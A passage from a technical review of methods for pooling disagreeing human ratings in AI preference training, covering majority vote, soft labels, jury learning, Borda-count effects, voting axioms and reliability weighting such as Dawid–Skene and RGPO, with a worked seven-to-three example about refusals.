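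Eckman and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation with two types of rater, a strict type and a lenient type that was less likely to call a tweet offensive. The types were equally common in the population, but one training set had twice as many labels from the lenient type. The researchers corrected it by including each label from the strict type twice. A classifier trained on the corrected data predicted the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on a representative panel. Its accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts hardly changed, because a verdict changes only when the predicted share crosses 50%. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, the correction clearly helped only on disputed tweets.

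This was a favourable test because the rater's type was the only systematic source of disagreement and the researchers knew the population shares exactly. A real developer has to decide which population to match. The weights would differ depending on whether the developer chose a country's adults, the product's current users or everyone the model might affect.

### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) have the developer state whose judgments should count. They trained a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new comment. The developer specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median jury's verdict.

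The number of seats a group gets on a jury acts as its weight. A ten-seat jury with five seats for the dissenters' group would reproduce the even split from population reweighting. The software could not assemble this jury from the example panel, though, because it blocks juries that need more members of a group than the data contains.

One study used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. A standard classifier's predictions of individual raters' scores were off by 0.90 points on average. The error fell to 0.81 when the model was given each rater's demographic groups, and to 0.61 when it was also given the rater's identity. The standard classifier's error was much larger for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), and modelling individual raters nearly closed that gap (0.65 and 0.62).

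Sixteen moderators of online communities then designed juries. The original raters were 74% White, and the share of non-White members was 2.9 times as large in the moderators' juries. On average, a jury's verdict differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments, mostly those with more disagreement than usual among raters. The researchers didn't compare the moderators' juries with a jury that matched the original raters, so some of those differences may have come from the better prediction model rather than the makeup of the juries.

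Coyne cites jury learning as an example of authority. Jury learning counts as authority only if the jury is representative or the people affected have a say in choosing it. If the developer alone chooses all the jurors, the result is closer to extension, because the developer is selecting people who will give the answer it wants. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could choose racist jurors and get a racist classifier, or use the jury to avoid blame. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders try other juries.

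Later work has mostly refined how models represent raters. *Beyond Consensus* describes three such systems. One routes predictions through specialized components for demographic groups, another generates a small add-on to the model for each rater, and the third infers a separate correct label for each subgroup. The survey finds that the most successful methods share information across raters without treating them as identical, which helps when each person has judged only a few items.

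### What groups leave out

Giving groups weights or jury seats works best when members of a group think alike, but they usually don't. In Ali and colleagues' data, agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale that, like kappa, corrects for chance.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested how well demographic traits predict a person's judgments. They trained a language model on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people in five tasks, including judging politeness and offensiveness. Knowing a rater's age, gender, race and education improved predictions slightly, and knowing the rater's identity improved them much more. For raters the model hadn't seen in training, adding demographics to the text improved predictions very little. The gain for raters it had seen came mainly from those with a unique combination of traits, which the model could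 use to identify them. Some of the improvement that Gordon and colleagues got from group information may have the same explanation, since their test included raters from the training data. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) had already found no significant gain from adding group-specific layers to a model of individual raters. Its title refers to the mistake of inferring what a person thinks from their group's average.

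These results are compatible with the group differences that Ali and colleagues found, because two groups' averages can differ even when their members' judgments overlap almost completely. But the results limit what demographic reweighting can achieve. If 50% of women and 45% of men call an answer toxic, 46.5% of a panel that is 70% men will call it toxic. Giving men and women equal total weight raises that share to 47.5%.

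Reweighting raters by a trait has more effect when the trait is closely related to what they disagree about. Orlikowski and colleagues cite concurrent work in which attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics. For disputes about refusals, a developer could ask raters how much risk they would accept to get useful information, then weight them to match the public's answers to the same question. This requires a survey of the public, and official statistics rarely cover such attitudes.

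Raters who share a trait may disagree even when the trait is closely related to the judgment. Suppose four of the ten raters belong to a group that makes up half the population, and three of those four are the only raters who prefer refusing. Weighting the group to match its share of the population gives each member a weight of 1.25. This raises the share for refusing from 30% to 37.5%, so complying still wins.

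Small groups also make the result less reliable. Survey researchers measure this with the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which is the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise estimate. With the weights of 1.67 and 0.71, the ten raters have an effective sample size of 8.4. If the panel had only one member of the group, that person would get a weight of 5 and represent half the population, and the effective sample size would fall to 3.6. *Beyond Consensus* warns that when models fill in a small group's missing judgments, their predictions may reflect stereotypes of the group because they have little data on it.

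Finally, someone has to choose the groups, and that choice can decide the outcome. Suppose the three dissenters are the panel's only religious members and also its only members under 30. If half the population is religious, weighting by religion gives refusing 50% of the total weight. If a fifth is under 30, weighting the same judgments by age gives it 20%. Weighting by both traits at once would require religious raters aged 30 or older, and the panel has none.

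## Majority vote, averages and keeping every label

Majority vote is the natural starting point for pooling. It needs no estimate of who is reliable, and anyone who has the votes can recompute the label. It is also accurate under conditions that the Marquis de Condorcet set out in 1785: there is a right answer, each rater is more likely than not to find it, and raters make their mistakes independently. If each rater is right with probability $p$, the majority of an odd number $n$ of raters is right with probability

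$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

When $p$ is 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time with three raters, 73% with nine and 98% with 101. When $p$ is 0.8, three raters are enough to reach 90%. If all raters are equally accurate, no other way of combining their votes does better. For checking facts or spotting broken answers, buying three judgments and taking a majority vote is a reasonable choice.

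Under the same formula, majority voting lowers accuracy if most raters share a misconception. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time, and hiring more raters lowers that further. Correlated votes, like those of the seven on the example panel, are also a problem. If their shared view is right 60% of the time, so is the panel's majority, and recruiting more people who think like them won't improve it.

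There may also be no single right answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, instead of picking the best one. Three people judged each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. The researchers interpret this as a sign of several legitimate cultural viewpoints. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

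The 79% is weak evidence for that interpretation. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced the same pattern in about 80% of prompts. But the study does show a limit of comparisons, since a majority label marks the losing answer as the wrong choice even if most raters would have been happy with it.

### What each rule does with a seven-to-three split

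Let $\Delta = r_A - r_B$ be the reward model's lead for complying on one of the panel's contested comparisons. Majority vote turns the ten judgments into a single label for A, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$. This loss is 0.31 at a lead of 1, 0.05 at a lead of 3 and 0.002 at a lead of 6. It keeps falling as the lead grows, so no finite lead minimizes the loss on this comparison alone. In practice, the lead stops growing because training ends, developers penalize large rewards, or the same features affect scores on other comparisons.

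If the developer keeps every label, the loss is

$$-7\log\sigma(\Delta) - 3\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.7$, at $\Delta = \ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$. A soft label of 0.7 gives the same loss divided by ten, and therefore the same best gap. The two methods differ only if some comparisons have more raters than others. Keeping every label then gives a comparison with five raters more influence than one with three, while soft labels count both equally.

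Averaging the panel's votes gives 0.7. A developer can keep that number as a soft label or round it to the nearest valid label, 1, which makes averaging close to a majority vote.

| Rule | Target on a contested comparison | Best lead for complying |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, or a rounded average | 1 | No finite value |
| Soft label | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Every label kept | Seven labels for A, three for B | 0.85 |
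| One random rater per comparison | A with probability 0.7 | 0.85 on average over many similar comparisons |
| Disputed comparisons removed | None | Depends on the other comparisons |

Under majority vote, the training data would be the same if the developer had never hired the three dissenters. With soft labels, their labels reduce the reward advantage of complying, but complying still gets the higher reward, so a policy that simply maximizes reward will comply under either method.

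Removing disputed comparisons can still favor one side. On the panel, it leaves the thirty agreed comparisons, and the reward model will score refusals using whatever it learned from those. If the longer answer usually won, for example, short refusals will get low scores. The three dissenters then lose because of a pattern in unrelated data, without anyone having decided that they should.

A filter that keeps only unanimous comparisons also discards many that aren't contested. If ten raters agree on which answer is better but each picks the wrong one by mistake 5% of the time, their labels all match on only about 60% of comparisons. A developer who pays for more raters per comparison therefore gets less training data. Filtering makes more sense for finding comparisons to investigate than for deciding what a model should learn about refusals.

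### How much people care

Votes record which answer people prefer, but not how much the choice matters to them. Suppose that each of the seven gains 1 unit of benefit when the model complies instead of refusing, and each of the three loses 5. The vote favours complying by seven to three, but the total benefit is

$$7 \times 1 - 3 \times 5 = -8,$$

which favours refusing. If the three lost only 2 each, the total would be +1 and complying would win on both counts. Everyone votes the same way in both cases, so no rule that uses only the votes can tell them apart. Keeping every label doesn't help here. The lead of 0.85 reflects how many people are on each side, and would be 0.85 whether the three were mildly annoyed or seriously harmed.

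*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no fixed method can always recover how answers rank by average benefit. It gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students may miss information they need to afford college.

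Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled comparisons rank answers by average benefit if people's differences from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and that distribution isn't too unusual. Disagreement about two answers is then symmetric around the average, so the majority prefers the answer with the higher average benefit. The panel doesn't meet these conditions. The average benefit of complying is −0.8, with seven people 1.8 above it and three people 4.2 below.

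Developers could recover some of this information by keeping finer grades such as "much better", which they usually throw away. But one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and raters who know that strong opinions count for more have a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

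### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

When a prompt has more than two answers, a reward model trained on every label can rank one answer above another even when most raters prefer the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer an answer to another, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

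The reason is fairly simple. Write $p_{ab}$ for the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. Leaving aside a small penalty on large rewards, the best fit satisfies

$$\sum_b p_{ab} = \sum_b \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

for every answer $a$. The left side is how often $a$ wins in the data, and the right side is how often the model expects it to win. A higher reward raises every term on the right, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher reward.

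Suppose one of the panel's contested prompts has four answers: one that complies and three refusals of different quality. The seven raters prefer the answer that complies, and the three prefer any refusal to it, but all ten rank the refusals in the same order.

| Answer | Rank among the seven | Rank among the three | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: complies | 1 | 4 | 0.70 |
| B: refuses and explains why | 2 | 1 | 0.77 |
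| C: refuses curtly | 3 | 2 | 0.43 |
| D: refuses and lectures the user | 4 | 3 | 0.10 |

A beats every other answer by seven to three, so a reward model trained on majority labels ranks A first. A model trained on every label ranks B first, because B beats C and D unanimously, while the same three raters vote against A every time. This second model ranks answers by Borda count, which slightly reflects the intensity of raters' preferences because it depends on how many answers each rater places between A and B.

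But the trace is unreliable because it depends on which answers the developer happened to include. Without D, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.65, so A leads again although no rater has changed their mind. Raters can also game the count. With all four answers present, the seven could put A first again by falsely ranking B last. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, which voting theorists have long known about.

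Most preference datasets contain only two answers per prompt. The Borda count is then the share of votes and agrees with the majority. Effects like the one in the table can still occur if the reward model treats answers to different prompts as similar, but the theorem doesn't give their size.

### Failures that voting theory reveals

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test reward learning against two requirements from voting theory. One of these, pairwise majority consistency, says that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can express that ranking, the learning method must produce it. Training on every label violates this requirement in the four-answer example, where the ranking A, B, C, D agrees with every majority but the trained reward model puts B first.

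Pareto optimality is a weaker requirement. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer must get the higher reward. The Borda count is guaranteed to satisfy this only when the reward model can score each answer separately. Real reward models instead compute scores from features that answers share. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, a linear reward, where the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They prove that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with a wide range of similar losses, can violate both requirements.

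Their counterexample works with the panel's seven-to-three split. It uses three answers with two features each: $a = (2, 1)$, $b = (1, 1)$ and $c = (0, 0)$. Seven raters value both features equally and rank the answers $a$, $b$, $c$. The other three dislike the first feature, don't care about the second, and rank the answers in reverse. The best-fitting rewards are evenly spaced, with $a$ as far above $b$ as $b$ is above $c$. The only linear reward with that spacing counts the first feature and ignores the second.

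An answer at $(-0.01, 0.02)$ is almost identical to $c$. The seven prefer it to $c$ because it gains more on the second feature than it loses on the first, and the three prefer it because it has less of the first. The reward model scores it below $c$ even though all ten raters prefer it. Adding this comparison to the training data doesn't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues add a near-copy of every answer to the data, and when the copies are close enough to the originals, the fit barely changes.

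Ge and colleagues construct rules based on majority labels that satisfy pairwise majority consistency, but prove that every linear rule using only those labels violates Pareto optimality on some data. They also design a voting rule that meets both requirements, but it doesn't work by minimizing a loss, so it doesn't fit easily into the way developers train reward models.

Pareto optimality can fail even when rewards are more complex than linear functions. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and limits on their parameters. They explain that disagreement keeps rewards small, much as the three dissenters limit the lead to 0.85. Within this limited range, fitting favors comparisons that are common or involve large differences, at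 the expense of small differences that everyone agrees about.

This suggests that both the choice of comparisons and the rule for pooling them matter. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under some further assumptions, linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two answers in each comparison always differ by the same amount. No real dataset is this regular, and even if one were, the rewards could still contradict a consistent majority.

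These theorems establish that bad datasets exist for a given kind of reward model, but not how often a reward model built from a large language model would contradict a unanimous panel on real comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy also note that unanimity becomes unlikely with many raters. They think the requirement is more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty.

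### Reward models trained on votes and on every label

In theory, a reward model trained on every label should score one answer well above the other where raters agree, and only slightly above it where they don't. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Bradley–Terry reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, once on majority labels and once on every rater's label. The table below shows the results for MultiPref from the first version of their paper. Each figure is the average probability that the reward model gave to whichever answer it favoured, so 0.5 would mean no preference.

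| Test pairs | Majority labels | Every label |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner (127 pairs) | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Most raters called a tie (141) | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Diverging preferences (178) | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Significant preferences for opposite answers (74 of the 178) | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Keeping every label made the reward model less confident, but by almost the same amount on agreed and diverging pairs. The preferred response still had a slightly larger lead on the most divisive pairs than on pairs where raters agreed. On HelpSteer2, the model trained on every label gave the response it preferred 0.72 on agreed pairs and 0.68 on diverging ones, a small difference in the right direction.

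This probably happens because the reward model can't predict from the text which comparisons people will dispute. The loss function isn't the cause, since with a target of 0.7 it is minimized at a gap of 0.85. On the example panel, 370 of the 400 judgments agree with the majority. A reward model that could identify the majority's choice but not the contested comparisons would minimize its loss by giving that choice a probability of $370/400 = 0.925$ everywhere. Its gap in favor of complying would then be about 2.5, three times the 0.85 implied by the labels on the contested comparisons.

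Keeping every label didn't make the models better at predicting individual raters' choices either. Accuracy on MultiPref was 64.8% with every label and 66.3% with majority labels. On HelpSteer2 it was 67.8% and 68.3%. With around 500 test pairs per dataset, these differences are too small to favour either method. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a small gap between two rewards is a sign of diverging preferences. Under both methods, using the gap to identify diverging preferences was slightly worse than guessing, so developers can't find contested comparisons by looking for close scores.

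### Five rules compared with DPO

Ali and colleagues report evidence for keeping every label that looks much stronger. They used DPO, which trains the policy without a separate reward model, and their raters scored single answers on a five-point scale instead of comparing two. They built five versions of the toxicity data from the same ratings and tuned the same seven models on each. The table gives the average change in the toxicity score compared with no tuning.

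| Rule | Change in toxicity | Labels available |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating kept | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest rating | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 | About 260 |

The paper's headline claim, that preserving disagreement reduces toxicity 53% more than majority vote does, is based on these results. But the difference may instead come from the number of labels, shown in the last column. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many labels as majority vote. About 85% of answers received differing ratings, so the unanimous set has only about a twentieth as many labels as the full set. (The 260 is an estimate from that percentage.) Ali and colleagues equalized the amount of data when they compared demographic groups, but they don't describe doing so for this experiment.

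Taking one rater's rating per answer helps separate the two explanations, because it preserves roughly the same mix of opinions across the dataset as keeping every rating, with a third of the labels. This rule did slightly worse than majority vote, but it should have ranked near the top if preserving disagreement were what reduced toxicity. The number of labels therefore probably accounts for much of the advantage of keeping every rating.

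Averaging and majority vote both produce one label per answer, so dataset size can't explain why averaging did better, but the rating scale may. With about three raters and five possible ratings, there is often no majority, and Ali and colleagues then broke the tie at random. In those cases, majority vote is the same as picking one rater at random, which would explain why those two rules scored so similarly. An average uses all the ratings, so if three people choose 2, 3 and 5, the rounded average is 3, while the tie-break could produce any of the three.

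Averaging hides the disagreement behind each label, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The experiment therefore supports using all the information raters supply, but gives little reason to think that disagreement itself made the models less toxic. Majority vote might do better on plain A-or-B comparisons, where three raters always produce a majority. Lower toxicity also isn't evidence that the models reflect minority views, because a model could become less toxic by ignoring a minority with a high tolerance for rudeness.

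### Majority labels in a hate speech classifier

A classifier sorts texts into categories instead of giving a policy a reward to pursue, but its developers face the same choice of labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports on three classifiers trained on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal by three crowd workers. One classifier was trained on majority labels and another on soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters, and the researchers averaged these outputs to get its verdict.

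| Result | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate raters, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where raters agreed | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Accuracy where they disagreed | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Average confidence in wrong verdicts on hateful-or-offensive disputes | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change in training can repair the damage, and that developers should change how they collect labels instead. The accuracy figures don't support so strong a conclusion. A classifier is scored on whether it matches the label that most of a post's three raters chose, and on a disputed post that label depends partly on which raters were chosen. Suppose that 60% of all potential raters would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. When a group of three splits, the majority chooses "hateful" only 60% of the time. A classifier that always predicted the wider population's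 majority label would therefore score 60% on such posts, so the actual scores of 55% to 58% may be close to the best possible.

Accuracy against the majority label also doesn't show whether a classifier has learned the minority's view. A soft label for a two-to-one split still gives the majority's category the highest probability, so a classifier that outputs only its most likely category will usually give the same answer whether it was trained on soft labels or majority votes. All three classifiers matched a dissenting rater on about 30% of disputed posts.

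The confidence figures are more informative. Majority labels made the classifier more confident in its mistakes on posts where raters disagreed about whether the content was hateful or merely offensive. This fits the training targets, since a label of 1 rewards the certainty that a label of 0.67 penalizes. But the study covers only one dataset and one type of model (BERT, a small language model from 2018), and three raters per post are too few to distinguish a difference in values from a rating mistake. Muhumuza and colleagues only hypothesize that the result extends to reward models. Zhang and colleagues' results partly support this hypothesis. Majority labels also made their reward models more confident, but the increase was about the same whether raters agreed or disagreed on a comparison.

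## Weighting raters by how well they agree with the others

Majority vote is the best way to combine raters' votes if all raters are equally accurate, but usually some know the subject better than others, and some click through without reading. A developer who knew each rater's accuracy could give the more accurate ones more influence, but measuring accuracy normally requires an answer key, which preference data don't have. Agreement-based weights use the raters' consensus as the answer key.

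### Inferring the answers and the error rates together

The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979). Their paper, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from medical records when nobody knows the patient's true response. The method assumes that every item has one hidden true label. Each rater $j$ has a confusion matrix, whose entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that the rater gives label $k$ when the true label is $t$. The method also assumes that, given the true label, raters make mistakes independently.

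The algorithm starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps. One step estimates the error rates from the current guess:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,[\,y_{ij}=k\,]}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}, \qquad \pi_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \gamma_{it}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the label that rater $j$ gave item $i$, the bracket is 1 if that label was $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma_{it}$ is the current probability that item $i$'s true label is $t$. The sums for $C$ run over the items that rater $j$ judged. The number $\pi_t$ measures how common each true label is among all $N$ items. The other step uses these error rates to update the guess:

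$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

A label becomes more probable if the raters who chose it are rarely wrong. The algorithm repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

With two equally common labels and a single accuracy $p_j$ for each rater, the second step is a weighted vote. Each rater adds $\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$ to the log-odds of the label they chose. This weight is 0 for a rater who guesses at random, 1.10 at an accuracy of 0.75 and 3.89 at 0.98. It is negative below 0.5, because a label from a rater who is usually wrong is evidence for the other label.

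Weighting by agreement works very well when some raters are guessing. Suppose three of ten raters are always right and the other seven flip coins. A majority vote, with ties broken at random, is right 86% of the time. Given enough comparisons, the algorithm ends up choosing the same answers as the three reliable raters, because they always agree with each other while the rest agree with anyone only half the time. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) makes the same point about experts outnumbered by spammers. It also describes how majority vote can do better when raters are expert on only one type of item, because the Dawid–Skene model treats them as reliable on the other type too.

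### The example panel under this method

In the example panel, three raters also always agree with each other, but so do the other seven. If the majority vote is the starting consensus, the three match it on 30 of 40 comparisons, an accuracy of 0.75, and the seven match it on all 40. An accuracy of 1 would give the seven infinite weight, so suppose the developer caps accuracy at 0.98.

On a contested comparison, the odds that complying is the "true" preference are then

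$$\frac{(0.98/0.02)^7}{(0.75/0.25)^3} = \frac{49^7}{3^3} \approx 25 \text{ billion to } 1.$$

If all ten raters had an accuracy of 0.75, a seven-to-three vote would give odds of only 81 to 1. The next round changes nothing, because the inferred labels are the majority's labels and the dissenters still match 30 of them. The method therefore treats a 70–30 split as nearly certain and rates three careful people as wrong a quarter of the time.

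A milder version multiplies each vote by the rater's accuracy. The dissenters' share then falls from 30% to

$$\frac{3 \times 0.75}{3 \times 0.75 + 7 \times 0.98} \approx 24.7\%,$$

and the best lead for complying in the Bradley–Terry model rises from 0.85 to 1.11.

How much the dissenters lose depends on how many of the forty comparisons are contested.

| Contested comparisons | Dissenters' estimated accuracy | Log-odds weight | Share when votes are multiplied by accuracy |
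|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 40 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 24.7% |
| 20 of 40 | 0.50 | 0 | 17.9% |
| 24 of 40 | 0.40 | −0.41 | 14.9% |

With 20 contested comparisons, the dissenters' votes have no effect on the inferred labels. With 24, each vote they cast for refusing multiplies the odds of complying being the inferred label by 1.5. Their votes also have negative weight on the other 16 comparisons, where they count against an answer that everyone prefers.

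The raters are the same in every row, and only the mix of prompts changes. A developer who added forty easy comparisons to the original panel would raise the dissenters' accuracy to 0.875 without learning anything new about them. The low weight that dissenters get from a dispute about refusals can also carry over to other topics. If a later comparison depends on a fact that the dissenters know, each of their votes still has a weight of 1.10, against 3.89 for everyone else.

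The data would also support the opposite conclusion. If the algorithm starts from the dissenters' labels, the three dissenters get an accuracy of 0.98 and the other seven raters get 0.75. The odds on a contested comparison are then $49^3/3^7$, or about 54 to 1 in favour of refusing, and later rounds settle at about 44 to 1. Both solutions are stable. The majority's solution fits the data better, but only because it implies 30 wrong judgments in total rather than 70, so the method rates the larger bloc as more accurate because it is larger.

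Full confusion matrices don't fix this. In Dawid and Skene's setting, the labels have fixed meanings, so a matrix can record that one observer diagnoses an illness too readily. In a comparison, A and B are only positions on a screen. If answers appear in random order, the matrix can show that a rater favours the left side or often declares ties, but not that the rater prefers refusals.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated this problem with 150 raters, 80% in one group and 20% in another. Each of 500 items got five labels, and the two groups held opposite views on "divisive" items. As the share of divisive items rose, majority vote, Dawid–Skene and a related model called MACE kept recovering the larger group's labels but increasingly missed the smaller group's. This was inevitable, since one label can't match two opposite views. MACE's estimates of raters' competence also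 had a correlation of only 0.58 with how often the raters actually answered carefully, compared with 0.81 for a model that allowed each group its own true label. Ivey and colleagues warn that developers could therefore mistake good raters who disagree for bad ones.

### RGPO

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the Dawid–Skene model to language model training. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), runs the two-step algorithm on all the judgments to find whether A, B or a tie is the most probable label for each comparison. It treats that label as the true preference and drops ties from training.

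Each rater then gets a reliability score, the average of the confusion matrix's diagonal:

$$q_j = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(C^{(j)}_{AA} + C^{(j)}_{\text{tie,tie}} + C^{(j)}_{BB}\right)$$

This score weights ties as heavily as judgments that A is better or that B is better. Someone who is always right about A and B but never calls a tie can't score above 0.67. The average score on MultiPref was 0.646, so the score may partly measure willingness to call ties. The lowest scores, below 0.4, belonged mainly to people who had judged very few comparisons.

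The next step gives each comparison a weight. Among raters who picked a side, let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the shares for each answer, with each vote counted in proportion to $q_j$. The weight depends on the entropy of that split, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the shares are equal:

$$s = 1 + P_A\log_2 P_A + P_B\log_2 P_B, \qquad \tilde{s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{s}{\lambda} + 1\right)$$

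Finally, the weight multiplies the comparison's term in the DPO loss:

$$L = -\sum_i \tilde{s}_i \log\sigma(\Delta_i)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the chosen answer's DPO reward minus the rejected answer's.

Huang and colleagues give two examples from MultiPref. A comparison of explanations of a Sierpinski triangle gets a high weight because all four raters preferred the same one, while a comparison of ways to keep food warm gets a low weight because raters split. They say subjective advice and creative writing often get low weights.

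The weights vary less than this suggests. With $\lambda = 1$, the paper's default, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one gets 0.50. A contested comparison on the example panel, where the dissenters' share is 24.7%, gets 0.60. More importantly, multiplying a loss by a positive number doesn't move its minimum. RGPO labels the contested comparison simply "A", so its loss has no finite target, as under majority vote, and disagreement only slows the policy's movement towards complying.

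The fit could also class the ten contested comparisons as ties, since ties are the category that can account for divided votes. Training would then exclude those comparisons. Either way, no part of the training signal favours refusing.

Huang and colleagues anticipate the objection that there may be no true preference. They say the hidden label "serves as a statistical estimator" and isn't meant to force a single correct answer. But the algorithm scores raters against that label and counts every departure from it as an error. They also say that raters who judged many ambiguous comparisons won't be unfairly penalized. But the model has no term for how hard a comparison is, so it avoids penalizing those raters only where the inferred label stays uncertain, and on the panel the label is almost certain.

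### Results from RGPO

Huang and colleagues trained two open models on MultiPref and on HelpSteer2's disagreement data, using DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. The table shows win rates (%) on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares a model's answers to 500 difficult prompts with those of an older version of GPT-4. Before this training, Llama-3-8B scored 36.9% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.4%.

| Data and method | Llama-3-8B | Llama with RGPO | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen with RGPO |
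|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 43.7 | 46.6 | 78.2 | 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 36.1 | 37.6 | 82.8 | 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 51.9 | 53.1 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 35.0 | 36.7 | 74.8 | 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 6.1 | 26.1 | 56.7 | 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 40.0 | 41.8 | 76.4 | 78.5 |

When two measures from another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, are included, RGPO raised 32 of 36 scores and lowered the other four, all for Qwen. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO. The largest gains on Arena-Hard offset losses from training. SimPO on HelpSteer2 cut Llama's win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%, and RGPO brought it back only to 26.1%.

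The gain for DPO on MultiPref, where the win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, is more representative, but its size depends on $\lambda$. Across the six values tested, the win rate ranged from 44.3% to 46.6% with no clear trend, and the default value did best. All six beat plain DPO, but the paper lists a single random seed, so it's hard to say how much of such a small gain would remain after retraining.

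It is also unclear how much the reliability scores contribute. Under ordinary pooling, 12% of MultiPref comparisons came out as ties. Under RGPO, 29% did. On HelpSteer2 the share rose from 12% to 32%. Since both methods drop ties, RGPO trained on 19% fewer MultiPref comparisons than plain DPO, and the comparisons it lost were probably among the most disputed. (Training time per epoch fell by 19% too. Huang and colleagues credit cleaner data and adaptive weights, but having fewer comparisons is enough to explain it.)

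Using RGPO's inferred labels without its comparison weights gave 45.4% on Arena-Hard. Using the weights without the labels gave 42.5%, slightly worse than plain DPO. So most of the benefit comes from relabelling and dropping comparisons. The researchers also tested removing judgments that raters had marked as unsure or as guesses. This gave 45.2%, about half of RGPO's gain, but removed only 4% of judgments. A fairer test would drop as many comparisons as RGPO does, choosing those with the closest votes, to see whether estimating raters' reliability adds anything.

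The HelpSteer2 results give another reason for doubt. That dataset doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each judgment's position in the list as a stand-in. This turned roughly 1,000 people into six "raters", each a mixture of many individuals. The six reliability scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, which the researchers take as evidence that the stand-ins captured real differences in how people rate. But the scores could also differ because only items that received extra ratings have a fourth or fifth judgment, so the later positions may cover a different set of items. In the researchers' own profiles, the first three positions are similar and the later ones differ. If RGPO helps even when it can't identify individual raters, its benefit may have little to do with finding reliable people.

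### Letting the model judge the raters

The Dawid–Skene model needs several judgments per comparison, and commercial data may have only one. Three related methods avoid this requirement by comparing each judgment with what a model has learned from all the others.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each rater one reliability $\eta$ and let the policy act as a second opinion. If the policy currently puts the chance that the chosen answer is really better at $p$, the probability that the label is correct is

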